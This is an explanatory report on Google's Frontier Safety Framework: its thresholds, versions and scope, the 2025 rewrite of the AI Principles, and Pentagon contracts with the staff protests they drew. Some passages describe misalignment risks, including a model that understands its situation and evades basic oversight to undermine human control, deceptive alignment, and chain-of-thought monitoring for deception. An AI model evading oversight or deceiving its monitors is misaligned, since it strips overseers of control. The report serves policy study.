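# Google's Frontier Safety Framework and the company's other AI rules

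## Google's AI rules and who applies them

Google's Frontier Safety Framework is a set of protocols for identifying severe risks from the company's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and deciding how to reduce them. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon or make large cyber attacks much easier. Google published the first version in May 2024 and has revised it three times; version 3.1 dates from 17 April 2026. Under the framework, Google's staff test a model for dangerous abilities, choose safeguards, and judge whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model.

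The framework is one of about a dozen documents that Google and its parent company, Alphabet, use to govern their AI work or report on it. Some set out broad aims, some regulate customers' behaviour, and two exist because American securities law requires them. Knowing which part of the company is responsible for each document helps show who has to follow it.

### Alphabet, Google and Google DeepMind

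Alphabet is a holding company with a board of directors and shares that trade on the Nasdaq. Google created it in 2015 in a reorganisation that made Google its subsidiary. Google's products include Search, YouTube, Android, the cloud business and the Gemini app. Google DeepMind is a division of Google that, according to Fortune (2025), is responsible for developing the Gemini models. Google formed it in 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London laboratory it had bought in 2014, with its own research group Google Brain.

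Google and its AI division overlap in practice. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* identifies Koray Kavukcuoglu as both senior vice president of Google DeepMind and chief AI architect of Google.

Alphabet issues the documents for investors, and Google issues the company-wide principles, the security guidance and the terms for users. Google DeepMind publishes the Frontier Safety Framework on its own website, but the text is now written on behalf of the whole of Google. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a frontierrisk newsletter analysis by a member of the research organisation GovAI, points out that the latest version has "Google" where earlier versions had "Google DeepMind". The overview of version 3.0 (Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025) gave the purpose as enabling "AI innovation and deployment" consistent with the AI Principles, and version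 3.1 (2026) changed this to "Google's AI innovation and deployment". The new wording makes the framework read as a commitment by the whole company, though it does not settle which products and sister companies the framework covers.

It is also unclear who inside the company makes the decisions. Version 3.1 requires approval from "the appropriate governance function" before release, but does not name one. Its new governance section is three sentences long and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalating disputes. frontierrisk objects that it does not specify who is responsible for which decision, who can block a release, or what happens when internal teams disagree.

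Two bodies known from other sources might have a say in decisions under the framework, though Google does not mention them in its text. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote in December of that year that its Responsibility and Safety Council monitors emerging risks across teams and reviews ethics and safety assessments. The AGI Futures Council brings senior managers together with Alphabet directors to advise on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Google defines as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks.

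### The rules and documents

The AI Principles, which state how Google develops and uses AI, are the most general of the documents. Google published them in June 2018 and rewrote them on 4 February 2025. They apply to the whole company and contain no tests or thresholds. Google DeepMind says that they guide its overall safety practices and that it uses the Frontier Safety Framework alongside them.

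Google applies the principles through its AI Responsibility Lifecycle, a four-phase process for its research and product teams. Google's *Our approach to making AI helpful for everyone* describes responsible deployment as continuous work, from early research to monitoring after launch. A team can fail at the launch review, an expert check that a model or product must pass before Google releases it. The lifecycle and the review are both internal procedures, so outsiders know them mainly from Google's own descriptions.

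The Frontier Safety Framework is also a procedure, but it is published and covers a much narrower subject. It is written for the teams that build, test and release Google's most advanced models, and Google reserves the right to change it as research develops. It began as a voluntary policy but now seems to have a legal function too, since California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act place obligations on developers of advanced models. frontierrisk notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a separate document to meet these laws, and that Google does not appear to have done so.

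Google uses the Secure AI Framework (SAIF), introduced in June 2023, to secure its AI systems, from the data and infrastructure up to the finished application. It also offers SAIF to other organisations as guidance. In its annual progress report from February 2025, Google (2025) gave the number of security professionals who had taken a SAIF self-assessment and received a personalised list of AI risks. Google has also published papers on the safety of AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf. It calls one of these papers "aspirational", which makes it closer to a research agenda than a rule.

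Separate rules apply to customers. The Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, which Google first issued in 2023 and revised in December 2024, lists what people may not do with its generative AI products. Developers who use the models through AI Studio or the Gemini API, which connects other software to the models, also accept the Gemini API Additional Terms of Service, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. These are contracts, and Google can act against the account of anyone who breaks them. Google also publishes the Gemini policy guidelines, which describe what the Gemini app should avoid producing.

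Google reports on this work in several publications. A model card is a short public document on a single model. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes its purpose as providing essential information, including known limitations, mitigation approaches and safety performance. Google may update a card after release, and for some models it adds a longer safety report. For Gemini 4 Argon, announced at the end of September 2026, thezvi counted 14 pages of model card and 217 of safety report in *Gemini 4 Argon*. The annual Responsible AI Progress Report covers the whole company. In the 2025 edition, Google listed more than 300 research papers on responsibility and safety, and certification of the Gemini app, Google Cloud and Google Workspace under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

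Alphabet's own documents are for investors. The Form 10-K is the annual report that a listed company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, and it lists the risks that could hurt the business. The proxy statement goes to shareholders before the annual meeting and contains the proposals they vote on, some of which have concerned AI. Securities law makes Alphabet answerable for materially misleading statements in either document, and the AI Principles do not have this kind of outside check.

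| Document | Issuer | Date | Addressee | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Principles | Google | June 2018; rewritten 4 February 2025 | Google's staff and the public | Statement of principles |
| AI Responsibility Lifecycle and launch review | Google | Continuing | Research, model and product teams | Internal procedure |
| Frontier Safety Framework | Google, through Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024; version 3.1 of 17 April 2026 | Teams that build, test and release frontier models | Published procedure |
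| Secure AI Framework | Google | June 2023 | Google's engineers and outside organisations | Security guidance |
| Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy | Google | 2023; revised December 2024 | Users of generative AI products | Terms of service |
| Gemini API Additional Terms of Service | Google | Standing terms | Developers | Terms of service |
| Gemini policy guidelines | Google | Standing web page | The public and the teams behind the Gemini app | Content standard |
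| Model cards and safety reports | Google and Google DeepMind | With individual models | The public | Technical disclosure |
| Responsible AI Progress Report | Google | Annual; latest edition 2026 | The public | Company report |
| Form 10-K | Alphabet | Annual | Investors and the regulator | Securities filing |
| Proxy statement | Alphabet | Annual | Shareholders | Securities filing |

Google explains how the framework relates to its other AI rules in a single sentence in the section on scope. The framework "complements Google's suite of AI responsibility and safety practices, which address other risks", and they do so "in addition to the severe risks in scope of the Framework". On a plain reading, the other practices cover severe risks as well as ordinary ones, so two or more rules may apply to the same danger.

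Google treats the framework as a minimum. The framework lists only the safeguards needed to reduce a particular severe risk to an acceptable level, and Google warns that other considerations may lead to stricter measures for the same model. A model that satisfies the framework can therefore still fail a launch review for another reason.

### The framework's basic concepts

Google sorts severe risks into four risk domains:

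- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, usually shortened to CBRN. The concern is a model that helps someone develop, prepare or carry out an attack with such materials.
- Cyber. The concern is the same kind of help with a cyber attack.
- Harmful manipulation. Here Google worries about models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes situations. It calls its work in this domain exploratory and expects to revise it.
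- Machine-learning research and misalignment. A model might speed up or take over AI research so quickly that society loses its ability to manage the results. It might also be misaligned, which means that it pursues ends its developers did not intend.

The first three are risks that someone with bad intentions will misuse the model. The fourth also covers harm from the model itself or from Google's own use of it.

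Within each domain, Google defines one or more Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), which are capabilities at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a CCL, Google's staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could cause such harm and the smallest set of abilities it would need to do so. Because a CCL describes a model without safeguards, reaching one does not bar a model from release. Google must then show that its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable, and it supports that judgement with a safety case, an argument that reviewers can examine.

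Some CCLs are much easier to check than others. One of the two for machine-learning research applies when people have already used a model to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. The other applies when a model could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Google can look for both partly in its own laboratories. It argues that it can rely on evidence about its own progress because it does not expect other groups to put significantly more effort into such research.

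Version 3.1 added a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for risks of significant but not severe harm. There are two TCLs. The CBRN TCL concerns help to attackers with low to medium resources and differs from the CBRN CCL only in the scale of the harm. The stealth and situational awareness TCL concerns a model that understands its own circumstances and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that it will significantly undermine human control. Google applies proportionately lighter safeguards and review to models at these levels.

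frontierrisk welcomes the TCLs, because earlier versions tied safeguards mainly to the thresholds for severe harm. The same analysis finds both definitions wanting. Google does not explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins, and it does not specify which tests would show that a model has reached the stealth level. The objection carries weight, since the whole difference between the two CBRN thresholds rests on those two adjectives.

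Alert thresholds and TCLs both come before a CCL, but a TCL marks a smaller harm in its own right, while an alert threshold warns that a model may be near the larger one. Google sets the alert threshold slightly earlier than the CCL so that a model cannot cross the CCL unnoticed between rounds of tests. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google's staff assess how close it is to the CCL and draw up a response plan, which usually consists of safeguards. If they conclude that the model is still far from the CCL and its risks remain acceptable, they may move the alert threshold instead. That makes sense when the first setting was too cautious, but the same people set the threshold and decide whether to move it. Google's policy is to involve outside experts "as needed".

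Google's safeguards, which it calls mitigations, come in two kinds. Security mitigations keep outsiders from stealing or altering a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Deployment mitigations limit harm while the model is in use. They include training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its inputs and outputs, verifying users and closing accounts. Google DeepMind (2025) explained in April of that year that security matters for deployment mitigations because someone with direct access to the weights could bypass the guardrails. For the three misuse domains, Google requires an assessment of deployment mitigations only before external release. For the fourth domain, it also requires one for high-risk use by its own staff, such as automating AI research.

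### The cyber threshold as an example

The cyber domain has a single CCL, "cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it when it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift means extra help, and Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI. Because the level is based on expected harm, a model can reach it before anyone has used the model in an attack. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind said it concentrates on how far a model, as part of a larger AI system, could cut the cost of high-impact attacks.

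For models at this level, Google recommends Security Level 2+, which is the second level of a scale by RAND, an American research institute, with added protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google accepts that states might want to steal such a model but argues against a higher level. It reasons that automated defence and adaptation by society could reduce the harm from a theft, while tighter security would slow innovation. This is a judgement about trade-offs, and someone who expects defenders to adapt more slowly would set the level higher.

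Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, and Google kept its cyber mitigations in place. Since version 3.1 of the framework has no TCL for cyber, the alert threshold is the first threshold a model reaches in that domain.

Gemini 4 Argon came closer. In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google stated that it could not rule out the model, without safeguards, "approaching" the cyber CCL. It reached the same conclusion for the CBRN CCL and the stealth TCL. Approaching a CCL does not trigger Google's duty to write a safety case, which begins when a model has reached one. Telling the two apart is a matter of judgement, and Google concedes in the framework that its assessments will often be partly subjective. thezvi sees the same drift towards overall judgements at all the leading laboratories and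 argues that it works only where the safety culture is strong, though the practical decisions have so far seemed reasonable to him.

Google released Gemini 4 Argon in stages. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), Google first gave the model to trusted cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program, and planned a version without cyber guardrails for them and its own teams. It planned to release Argon to developers and consumers after strengthening its safeguards against cyber and CBRN misuse. This fits the framework's reasoning that a small, private release may carry much less risk than a public one. The private stage was short, and Hindustan Times reported that by late October 2026 Argon was widely available and Google was giving its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, to a select group of security experts.

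### From the 2018 principles to version 3.1

The terms above did not arrive together. Google added them over two years, on top of principles that were by then six years old.

- June 2018: Google publishes the AI Principles.
- 17 May 2024: Google DeepMind publishes version 1.0 of the framework, which makes it the third frontier AI company with such a document, by frontierrisk's count. In this version Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective computing power and after every three months of fine-tuning, the further training that follows a model's main training run. A model that met the warning condition had, confusingly, "passed".
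- 4 February 2025: version 2.0 appears on the same day as the rewritten AI Principles. Google DeepMind now uses the term "alert threshold", and states an intention to test its most powerful models "regularly".
- 22 September 2025: version 3.0 adds the CCL for harmful manipulation. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, also announced that Google would extend safety case reviews, until then a step before external launches, to large-scale internal use of models with advanced abilities in machine-learning research.
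- 17 April 2026: version 3.1 introduces the TCLs, raises the recommended security for the misuse domains to Level 2+, and merges misalignment, until then a separate exploratory domain, with machine-learning research. It also adds the section on governance and a glossary. Google wrote no new announcement for it and appended a short note to the one from September.

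## The AI Principles and their 2025 revision

When Google DeepMind published the first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, the AI Principles were almost six years old and included a list of technologies that Google would not build. Google removed the list less than nine months later. Every version of the framework refers to the principles, so the removal matters for the framework too.

### Project Maven and the 2018 text

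Google wrote the principles during a dispute with its staff over Project Maven, a US military programme for which it had developed AI to analyse drone footage. As Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 calling on the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the partnership, and dozens resigned in May. Google confirmed it would not renew the contract. Days later, on 7 June, Pichai published the principles on the company's blog.

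In that post Google called them "concrete standards" that would govern its research and affect its business decisions. There were seven objectives. Google wanted AI that benefits society, avoids unfair bias, is safe, remains accountable to people, protects privacy and meets high scientific standards. The seventh objective was to limit harmful uses, and it came with four factors for judging a likely use:

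- how close the technology is to a harmful use, or how easily someone could adapt it to one
- whether it is unique or generally available
- the scale of its impact
- whether Google is providing a general-purpose tool or developing a custom solution

Under a separate heading, "AI applications we will not pursue", Google listed four exclusions:

- Technologies likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would proceed only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
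- Weapons, and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury".
- Surveillance technologies that violate internationally accepted norms.
- Anything built for a purpose that conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

These exclusions were narrower than they are often remembered. The one on overall harm depended on weighing benefits against risks, and the one on surveillance depended on norms that Google did not specify. The weapons exclusion depended on a technology's principal purpose or implementation, so it is arguable whether it covers a general-purpose model that an army also uses. Pichai stated in the same post that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or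 Surveillance* noted that he did not say how Google would be accountable for following the principles. A later edition, Google's *AI Principles*, ended the list of exclusions with a warning that the list "may evolve".

The list still had some effect. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who resigned from the company that year, credits the principles with Google's 2018 decision to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract.

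### The text of 4 February 2025

Google announced the new principles in a blog post, *Responsible AI*, by Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. The same post introduced version 2.0 of the framework and the annual progress report. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) lists Hassabis among the leaders of the update and Manyika among the contributors. It describes the AI Principles as a guide for future versions of the framework, but does not mention that Google had rewritten the principles the same day.

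Google's current *Our AI Principles* replaces the seven objectives and four exclusions with three principles. "Bold innovation" covers research, scientific discovery and economic progress. "Responsible development and deployment" covers oversight, safety research, testing, privacy and intellectual property. "Collaborative progress, together" covers building tools for others and working with researchers, governments and civil society.

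| Subject | 2018 text | 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | Google proceeds where likely benefits "substantially exceed" foreseeable risks and downsides | Google develops and deploys AI where likely benefits "substantially outweigh" foreseeable risks |
| Unfair bias | A separate objective, with a list of sensitive characteristics such as race, gender and political belief | Part of one clause on testing and safeguards |
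| Safety | Cautious design; in appropriate cases, tests in constrained environments and monitoring after release | "Rigorous" design, testing, monitoring and safeguards; investment in safety research |
| Accountability | Feedback, explanations and appeal; human direction and control | Human oversight, due diligence and feedback |
| Privacy | Notice and consent, privacy safeguards, control over the use of data | A general commitment to privacy and security; respect for intellectual property is new |
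| Science | High standards of scientific excellence | The scientific method, rapid iteration, and AI as a means of discovery |
| Judging likely uses | Four factors | None |
| Weapons | Excluded where injury is the principal purpose or implementation | Not mentioned |
| Surveillance | Excluded where it violates internationally accepted norms | Not mentioned |
| International law and human rights | Google excludes technologies whose purpose contravenes them | Oversight and due diligence should align with them |
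| Collaboration | Sharing of AI knowledge, within the objective on science | A separate principle |

The removal of the pledges on weapons and surveillance attracted most of the attention, but the 2025 revision also dropped the 2018 commitments to offer people explanations, a chance to appeal, and notice and consent.

The 2025 revision kept the test for weighing benefits against risks almost word for word. In 2018, a project could pass that test and still be ruled out by the exclusion for weapons. Since February 2025, it has been the main test in the principles that could rule a project out, with the reference to international law and human rights as a possible second. That reference is now harder to apply. The 2018 wording was a promise not to build certain things, so a single project could break it. The 2025 wording commits Google to "appropriate" oversight and due diligence, and an outsider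 would need to know a good deal about Google's internal procedures to show a breach.

Hassabis and Manyika restored a little of this in the blog post, but not in the principles themselves. They wrote that Google's work would stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. They also said the company would consider whether an engagement needs custom research or relies on widely available technology, which resembles two of the four factors from 2018.

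### Reasons and objections

Hassabis and Manyika justified the revision partly by how AI had changed since 2018, from a niche research subject into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. They added that governments and international bodies such as the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had since published frameworks, which Google could treat as a common baseline. The two also described a global competition for leadership in AI, argued that democracies should lead, and wanted companies and governments with shared values to build AI that "supports national security".

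Hassabis expanded on this ten days later in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He argued that large language models were now widely available from many suppliers and that Western democratic values were under threat. He thought Google could help defend against cyber and biological attacks that AI makes easier. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, though he noted that some countries were building them. He insisted that Google's values and intent had not changed.

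The first reason explains why Google might want shorter, more general principles. It does not explain why Google had to remove the weapons exclusion, since a company can follow an international baseline and still refuse some work. The geopolitical reason does explain the removal, but defence against cyber and biological attacks was a weak example, because Google had already said in its 2018 post that it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity.

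Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the revision, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). Press reports sometimes overstated the change. Axios, for example, incorrectly described the deleted section as prohibiting military use.

Turner makes the most detailed objection from inside the company. He argues that a company commits to a principle in advance so that it cannot talk itself out of it when the benefits look large, and that a promise to weigh each case is therefore not a principle. He also reports that Hassabis later assured staff that the principles had not changed, which Turner finds impossible to reconcile with the removal of the prohibitions. Hassabis may well be right about his own intentions, but employees and the public cannot check them the way they could check Google's contracts against the 2018 list.

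### What the revision changed for the framework

For testing and safeguards, the revision of the principles left Google's frontier commitments unchanged. When Google's staff decide whether a model's risk is acceptable, they compare it with the framework's CCLs and TCLs. The framework's rules for that decision do not mention the principles, which have never had thresholds of their own. Version 2.0 of the framework was also stricter than version 1.0. Google DeepMind recommended a security level for each CCL, introduced a safety case before general release for models that reach a misuse CCL, and set out a first approach to deceptive alignment, the risk that an autonomous system deliberately undermines human control.

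The case that the revision weakened the framework rests on the phrase "consistent with our AI Principles". Google DeepMind used it in version 1.0, when the prohibitions still stood, and kept it in version 2.0, published the day Google removed the prohibitions, and in both versions since. The same phrase therefore commits Google to less. Suppose a customer wants a model to help choose targets for a weapon, and the model is well below every CCL. The framework would have allowed the release in 2024 and would allow it now. But in 2024 the project would probably have fallen under the weapons exclusion, whereas today Google's staff would weigh its benefits against its risks.

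This argument is limited because the phrase describes the framework's purpose and is not a condition staff must check before release. A breach of the principles was never automatically a breach of the framework. Google also describes the connection loosely, saying on its principles page that the principles "inform" the Secure AI Framework and the Frontier Safety Framework. The revision removed a restriction on use that had applied to frontier models alongside the framework, but it did not change the framework's own requirements.

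Nothing in the Frontier Safety Framework replaced the exclusions that Google deleted from its AI Principles. The framework's capability thresholds (CCLs) are now Google's most specific public commitments on AI harm, but they do not cover the same risks as the bans. Version 1.0 had CCLs for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Version 3.1 covers a wider range of risks, but neither version has a CCL for conventional weapons or surveillance. The timing of the two changes could suggest that Google exchanged the bans for the thresholds, but Google did not present them that way, and the framework was already in use before the revision.

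### Two tests of acceptable risk

The principles and the framework use different tests for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and a frontier model should in theory pass both. The principles require that the likely overall benefits "substantially outweigh" the foreseeable risks. Google does not define "substantially" or name the people who make this judgment.

Under the framework, Google DeepMind looks mainly at harm. Staff estimate how much a release would increase the likelihood of harm once safeguards are in place, and whether that increase is acceptable. Benefits count indirectly, because safeguards should be proportionate to the expected impact of the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". Staff may weigh benefits directly against risks only for the open release of a model's weights, which allows anyone to download and run the model. Google cannot reverse such a release, yet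 its benefits need only "outweigh" the risks, while the principles require every model's benefits to do so "substantially".

For deployment in the misuse domains, the framework also lets Google conclude that a release adds little risk if another company's public model has reached the same CCL or TCL and has weaker safeguards. For machine-learning research and misalignment, staff look at the model's tendencies and at past incidents. In all domains, Google can accept a lower level of security than the framework recommends if that level matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models.

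The two tests can give different answers. If a rival already sells a model that greatly helps amateurs with cyber attacks and has few safeguards, a similar Google model would add little danger, so it could pass the framework's test even if its benefits were modest. It could still fail under the principles, because those benefits might not substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. A model with enormous benefits, no rivals and a serious risk that safeguards cannot reduce could pass under the principles and fail under the framework. Much depends on whether staff applying the principles also discount harm that rival models would cause anyway, which is unclear from the text.

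There is a reasonable argument for the allowance, since withholding a model deprives ordinary users of its benefits and protects few people if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. But every company can reason the same way, so the least careful one ends up setting the standard. Google DeepMind described security in 2025 as a collective-action problem, in which one company's precautions lose much of their value unless others take them too. The rival might also improve its safeguards later, making Google's model the easier one to misuse. Google may update a risk assessment after release, but the framework does not require it to do so when a competitor becomes safer.

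### Defence agreements since 2025

Google had defence customers before it changed the principles. Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion agreement, Google and Amazon provide cloud infrastructure and AI technology to Israel. Google has maintained that the project was not intended for sensitive weapons or intelligence work, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*.

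Google's work for the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, grew quickly after the revision. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for all defence personnel that runs on Google's Gemini chatbot. Tom Lue, vice president of global affairs, told a Google DeepMind staff meeting in January 2026 that the company was "leaning more" into national security work, according to a Business Insider report cited by TechSpot. In March Google supplied AI agents for unclassified work at the Pentagon, which has a workforce of about three million.

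The classified agreement followed on 27 April 2026. Google described it as an amendment to an existing contract, and a spokesperson said the original dated from November. Reuters reported that such deals with the major laboratories were worth up to $200 million each. On 1 May the department named Google as one of eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

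What outsiders know of the terms comes mainly from reporting by The Information, which The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* summarises:

- The Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose".
- The system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.
- Google has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions by the government.
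- Google will help the government adjust its safety filters on request.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, considers the wording on surveillance and weapons legally weightless because "not intended for" expresses a wish and does not make such use a breach of contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center at New York University adds that "appropriate human oversight" need not mean that a person stands between the identification of a target and the order to fire. Google's terms also seem looser than those of OpenAI's February deal with the Pentagon, in which OpenAI said it kept full control of its safety systems. Anthropic lost a Pentagon deal that month after demanding contractual guarantees on surveillance and weapons, and sued.

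Google says it reviews every such contract. A spokesperson told the BBC that public-sector agreements go through a consistent process, which includes compliance with the company's acceptable use policies and AI principles, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. The principles therefore still play a part in defence work. Turner thinks the review sometimes stops projects, and cites a drone contract for which Google stopped bidding. But he doubts that it can work for the classified agreement. Reviewers have to know roughly what a customer will do to decide whether benefits substantially outweigh harms, and they can't learn that from the phrase "any lawful government purpose". The government would not report back to Google afterwards either. This seems a strong objection to applying the 2025 test to open-ended contracts, although reviewers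 could still estimate the likely range of uses, as they must for any general-purpose product.

### Whether the framework covers authorised military use

Version 3.1 of the framework defines misuse risk as the risk of "threat actors using critical capabilities of deployed or exfiltrated models to cause harm". The glossary does not define "threat actor". In security the term usually means an attacker, such as a criminal group or a hostile state, and it would be an odd term for a customer under contract. On the natural reading, the misuse domains do not cover harm that an authorised army causes with a Google model.

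The definitions of the individual CCLs are less clear. The CBRN level concerns actors with low to medium resources, which excludes most national armed forces. The cyber level does not specify an attacker and depends on expected harm at severe scale, so a military cyber operation could arguably count. But the safeguards for that level, such as account moderation and user verification, are meant to keep attackers out, and a military customer with permission to attack would pass them.

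At least part of the framework still applies to military customers. Supplying the Pentagon with a new frontier model is a release outside Google, so the usual capability assessment applies. Google can skip the assessment for small, private releases that it judges to be low-risk. A release on a classified network is private, but it is hard to describe as small when the department has three million staff. The exemption may not matter if Google has already assessed the same model for public release.

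The safeguards are a more practical problem. On a classified network, the government can ask for changes to the filters, and Google may be unable to see how people use the model. A risk assessment that assumes the public safeguards would then be wrong for the military version. The framework's list of factors that staff could consider includes the scope of a deployment and the chance that someone deactivates the safeguards, so Google could write a separate assessment for classified use, but the framework does not specifically require one.

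Turner raises a similar concern about misalignment, where the customer's intentions matter less. One safeguard in the framework is to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for signs of deception. Google's staff cannot do this on an isolated military network, and Turner expects that by default the military will lack people trained to do it. He describes his picture of the technical arrangements, a server inside a closed government system, as a guess. If he is right, Google would have less protection against a misaligned model where it could do a great deal of damage.

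### How employees responded

More than 600 employees signed a letter urging Pichai to refuse classified work on the day Google signed the agreement. More than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed the letter openly. The signatories argued that Google could not know how its models were used on classified networks, so the only way to avoid harmful uses was to reject the work. Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026) reported that Google had included conditions on surveillance and autonomous weapons in its proposal, similar to those Anthropic wanted.

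Turner did not think that Google had to refuse all classified contracts, and in March he had drafted 25 pages of rules for them. A review body under Google's chief scientist would have advised on contracts, and Google would have had to tell its AI employees, in a yearly report, about any decision to override it. More than 250 Google DeepMind employees signed a petition he organised that asked Jeff Dean, then chief scientist, to take up their concerns. By Turner's account, Hassabis referred the draft to two senior policy staff, who never gave him an assessment of it. Turner left after the deal.

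In May, British staff of Google DeepMind voted to unionise over the military contracts, according to Fortune's *DeepMind* news page. A month later a Google director resigned and said that management had lost its "moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Turner identifies him as René Mayrhofer, who worked on Android security. Dean left in August to start a company in which Google will invest, and Hassabis moved from chief executive of Google DeepMind to chairman (Axios, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*). Turner notes that no public information connects Dean's departure with the Pentagon.

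Two more researchers resigned in October. Andreas Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was insufficient to deploy AI responsibly in military and classified settings. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had joined to work on electricity grids, objected to the contracts with the United States and Israel. She also alleged that colleagues were afraid to speak out. Google replied that it has dedicated channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation.

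## Which companies, models and products the framework covers

Google sets out the scope of the Frontier Safety Framework in one paragraph, which covers the risk of severe harm from the abilities of frontier models and lists no companies or products. Most of the practical limits on what the framework covers come from the glossary that Google added in version 3.1 and from conditions in the rules on testing and release.

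### Google, Google DeepMind and Alphabet

The change from "Google DeepMind" to "Google" that frontierrisk noticed in version 3.1 came in version 3.0, from September 2025, and was smaller than it sounds. The main text of version 1.0 (Google DeepMind, 2024) used the company's name only once, in a remark about tests it already ran for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, and otherwise mostly used "we" and "our models". Version 2.0 set approval rules for "Google models" and named three councils that might apply them, two from Google DeepMind and one from Google. Version 3.0 no longer mentioned the councils or Google DeepMind.

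In the glossary of version 3.1, Google DeepMind defines an external deployment as a release to "entities outside of Google" and an internal deployment as one restricted to Google employees. Use by an engineer in the cloud business is therefore as internal as use by a researcher in the London laboratory. The critical capability level (CCL) for automating AI research also refers to "any team of researchers at Google", so it includes teams outside Google DeepMind.

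The framework never mentions Alphabet, so it is unclear how it applies to Google's sister companies. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs, belong to Alphabet but are not part of Google. Read literally, the text makes them "entities outside of Google", so giving either of them a new frontier model would be an external deployment, with the same duties as a release to an unrelated customer. Google may treat them as part of the company in practice, but nothing in the text supports that. The framework also has no rules for models that the sister companies develop themselves.

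### What counts as a frontier model

Google defines a frontier model as one that is trained on a large data set, can perform a wide range of tasks, and has "high-impact capabilities". Its general abilities in reasoning and acting as an agent must also "near or exceed those of other Google models". Google DeepMind's website describes frontier models more simply as the company's "most powerful foundation models".

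Because Google compares its models only with each other, its best model would count as a frontier model even if competitors were far ahead. A model can also drop out of the category without becoming less dangerous. thezvi judged Gemini 4 Argon much stronger than Gemini 3.8 Flash in essentially every way. Even if 3.8 Flash was close to Google's best when it appeared, a new model of the same strength might now fall outside the definition.

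The CCLs do not move in this way, because they describe particular abilities. As Google's best models improve, a model could be well behind them and still be close to a CCL. Google partly addresses this by allowing staff to also check whether "models not on the frontier" need a critical capability assessment, but it does not promise that they will.

The definition contains no figure for computing power or test scores, and Google does not explain how close a model must be to its best models to count as "near". Outsiders could check a fixed figure more easily, but it would go out of date as training became more efficient.

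### When a new version needs a fresh assessment

AI developers save many intermediate states of a model during training, called checkpoints, and often release several versions. Google treats these as the same model if their base abilities "stem primarily from the same foundational training run". The rule matters because the framework sets a firm requirement for a critical capability assessment only before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. A later version needs another one only if two conditions are met:

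- The version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.
- Google believes that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risk acceptable.

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind required a further assessment whenever the first condition was met, and gave the second as the reason. Version 3.1 requires both conditions to hold, so Google can release a clearly stronger version without a full assessment if it thinks its earlier reasoning still stands. This can be sensible, since a model that has become better at translation is probably no more useful to someone building a weapon. However, staff must judge the risk before they run the tests that would best inform that judgment. Google reduces this problem by allowing shorter versions of its tests at this stage, but does not require them.

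Staff usually look for such increases after a round of post-training, the further training that follows the main run. They consider the version's origin, size, modality (the kinds of input and output it handles, such as text or images) and scores on general benchmarks. They compare it with the last checkpoint that went through a critical capability assessment, which may be older than the last release. If they compared it only with the last release, a series of small improvements could add up to a large one without triggering a new assessment. Version 3.1 also drops a limit from version 3.0, which said Google no longer had to reassess a model once it had retired it or deployed a more capable one.

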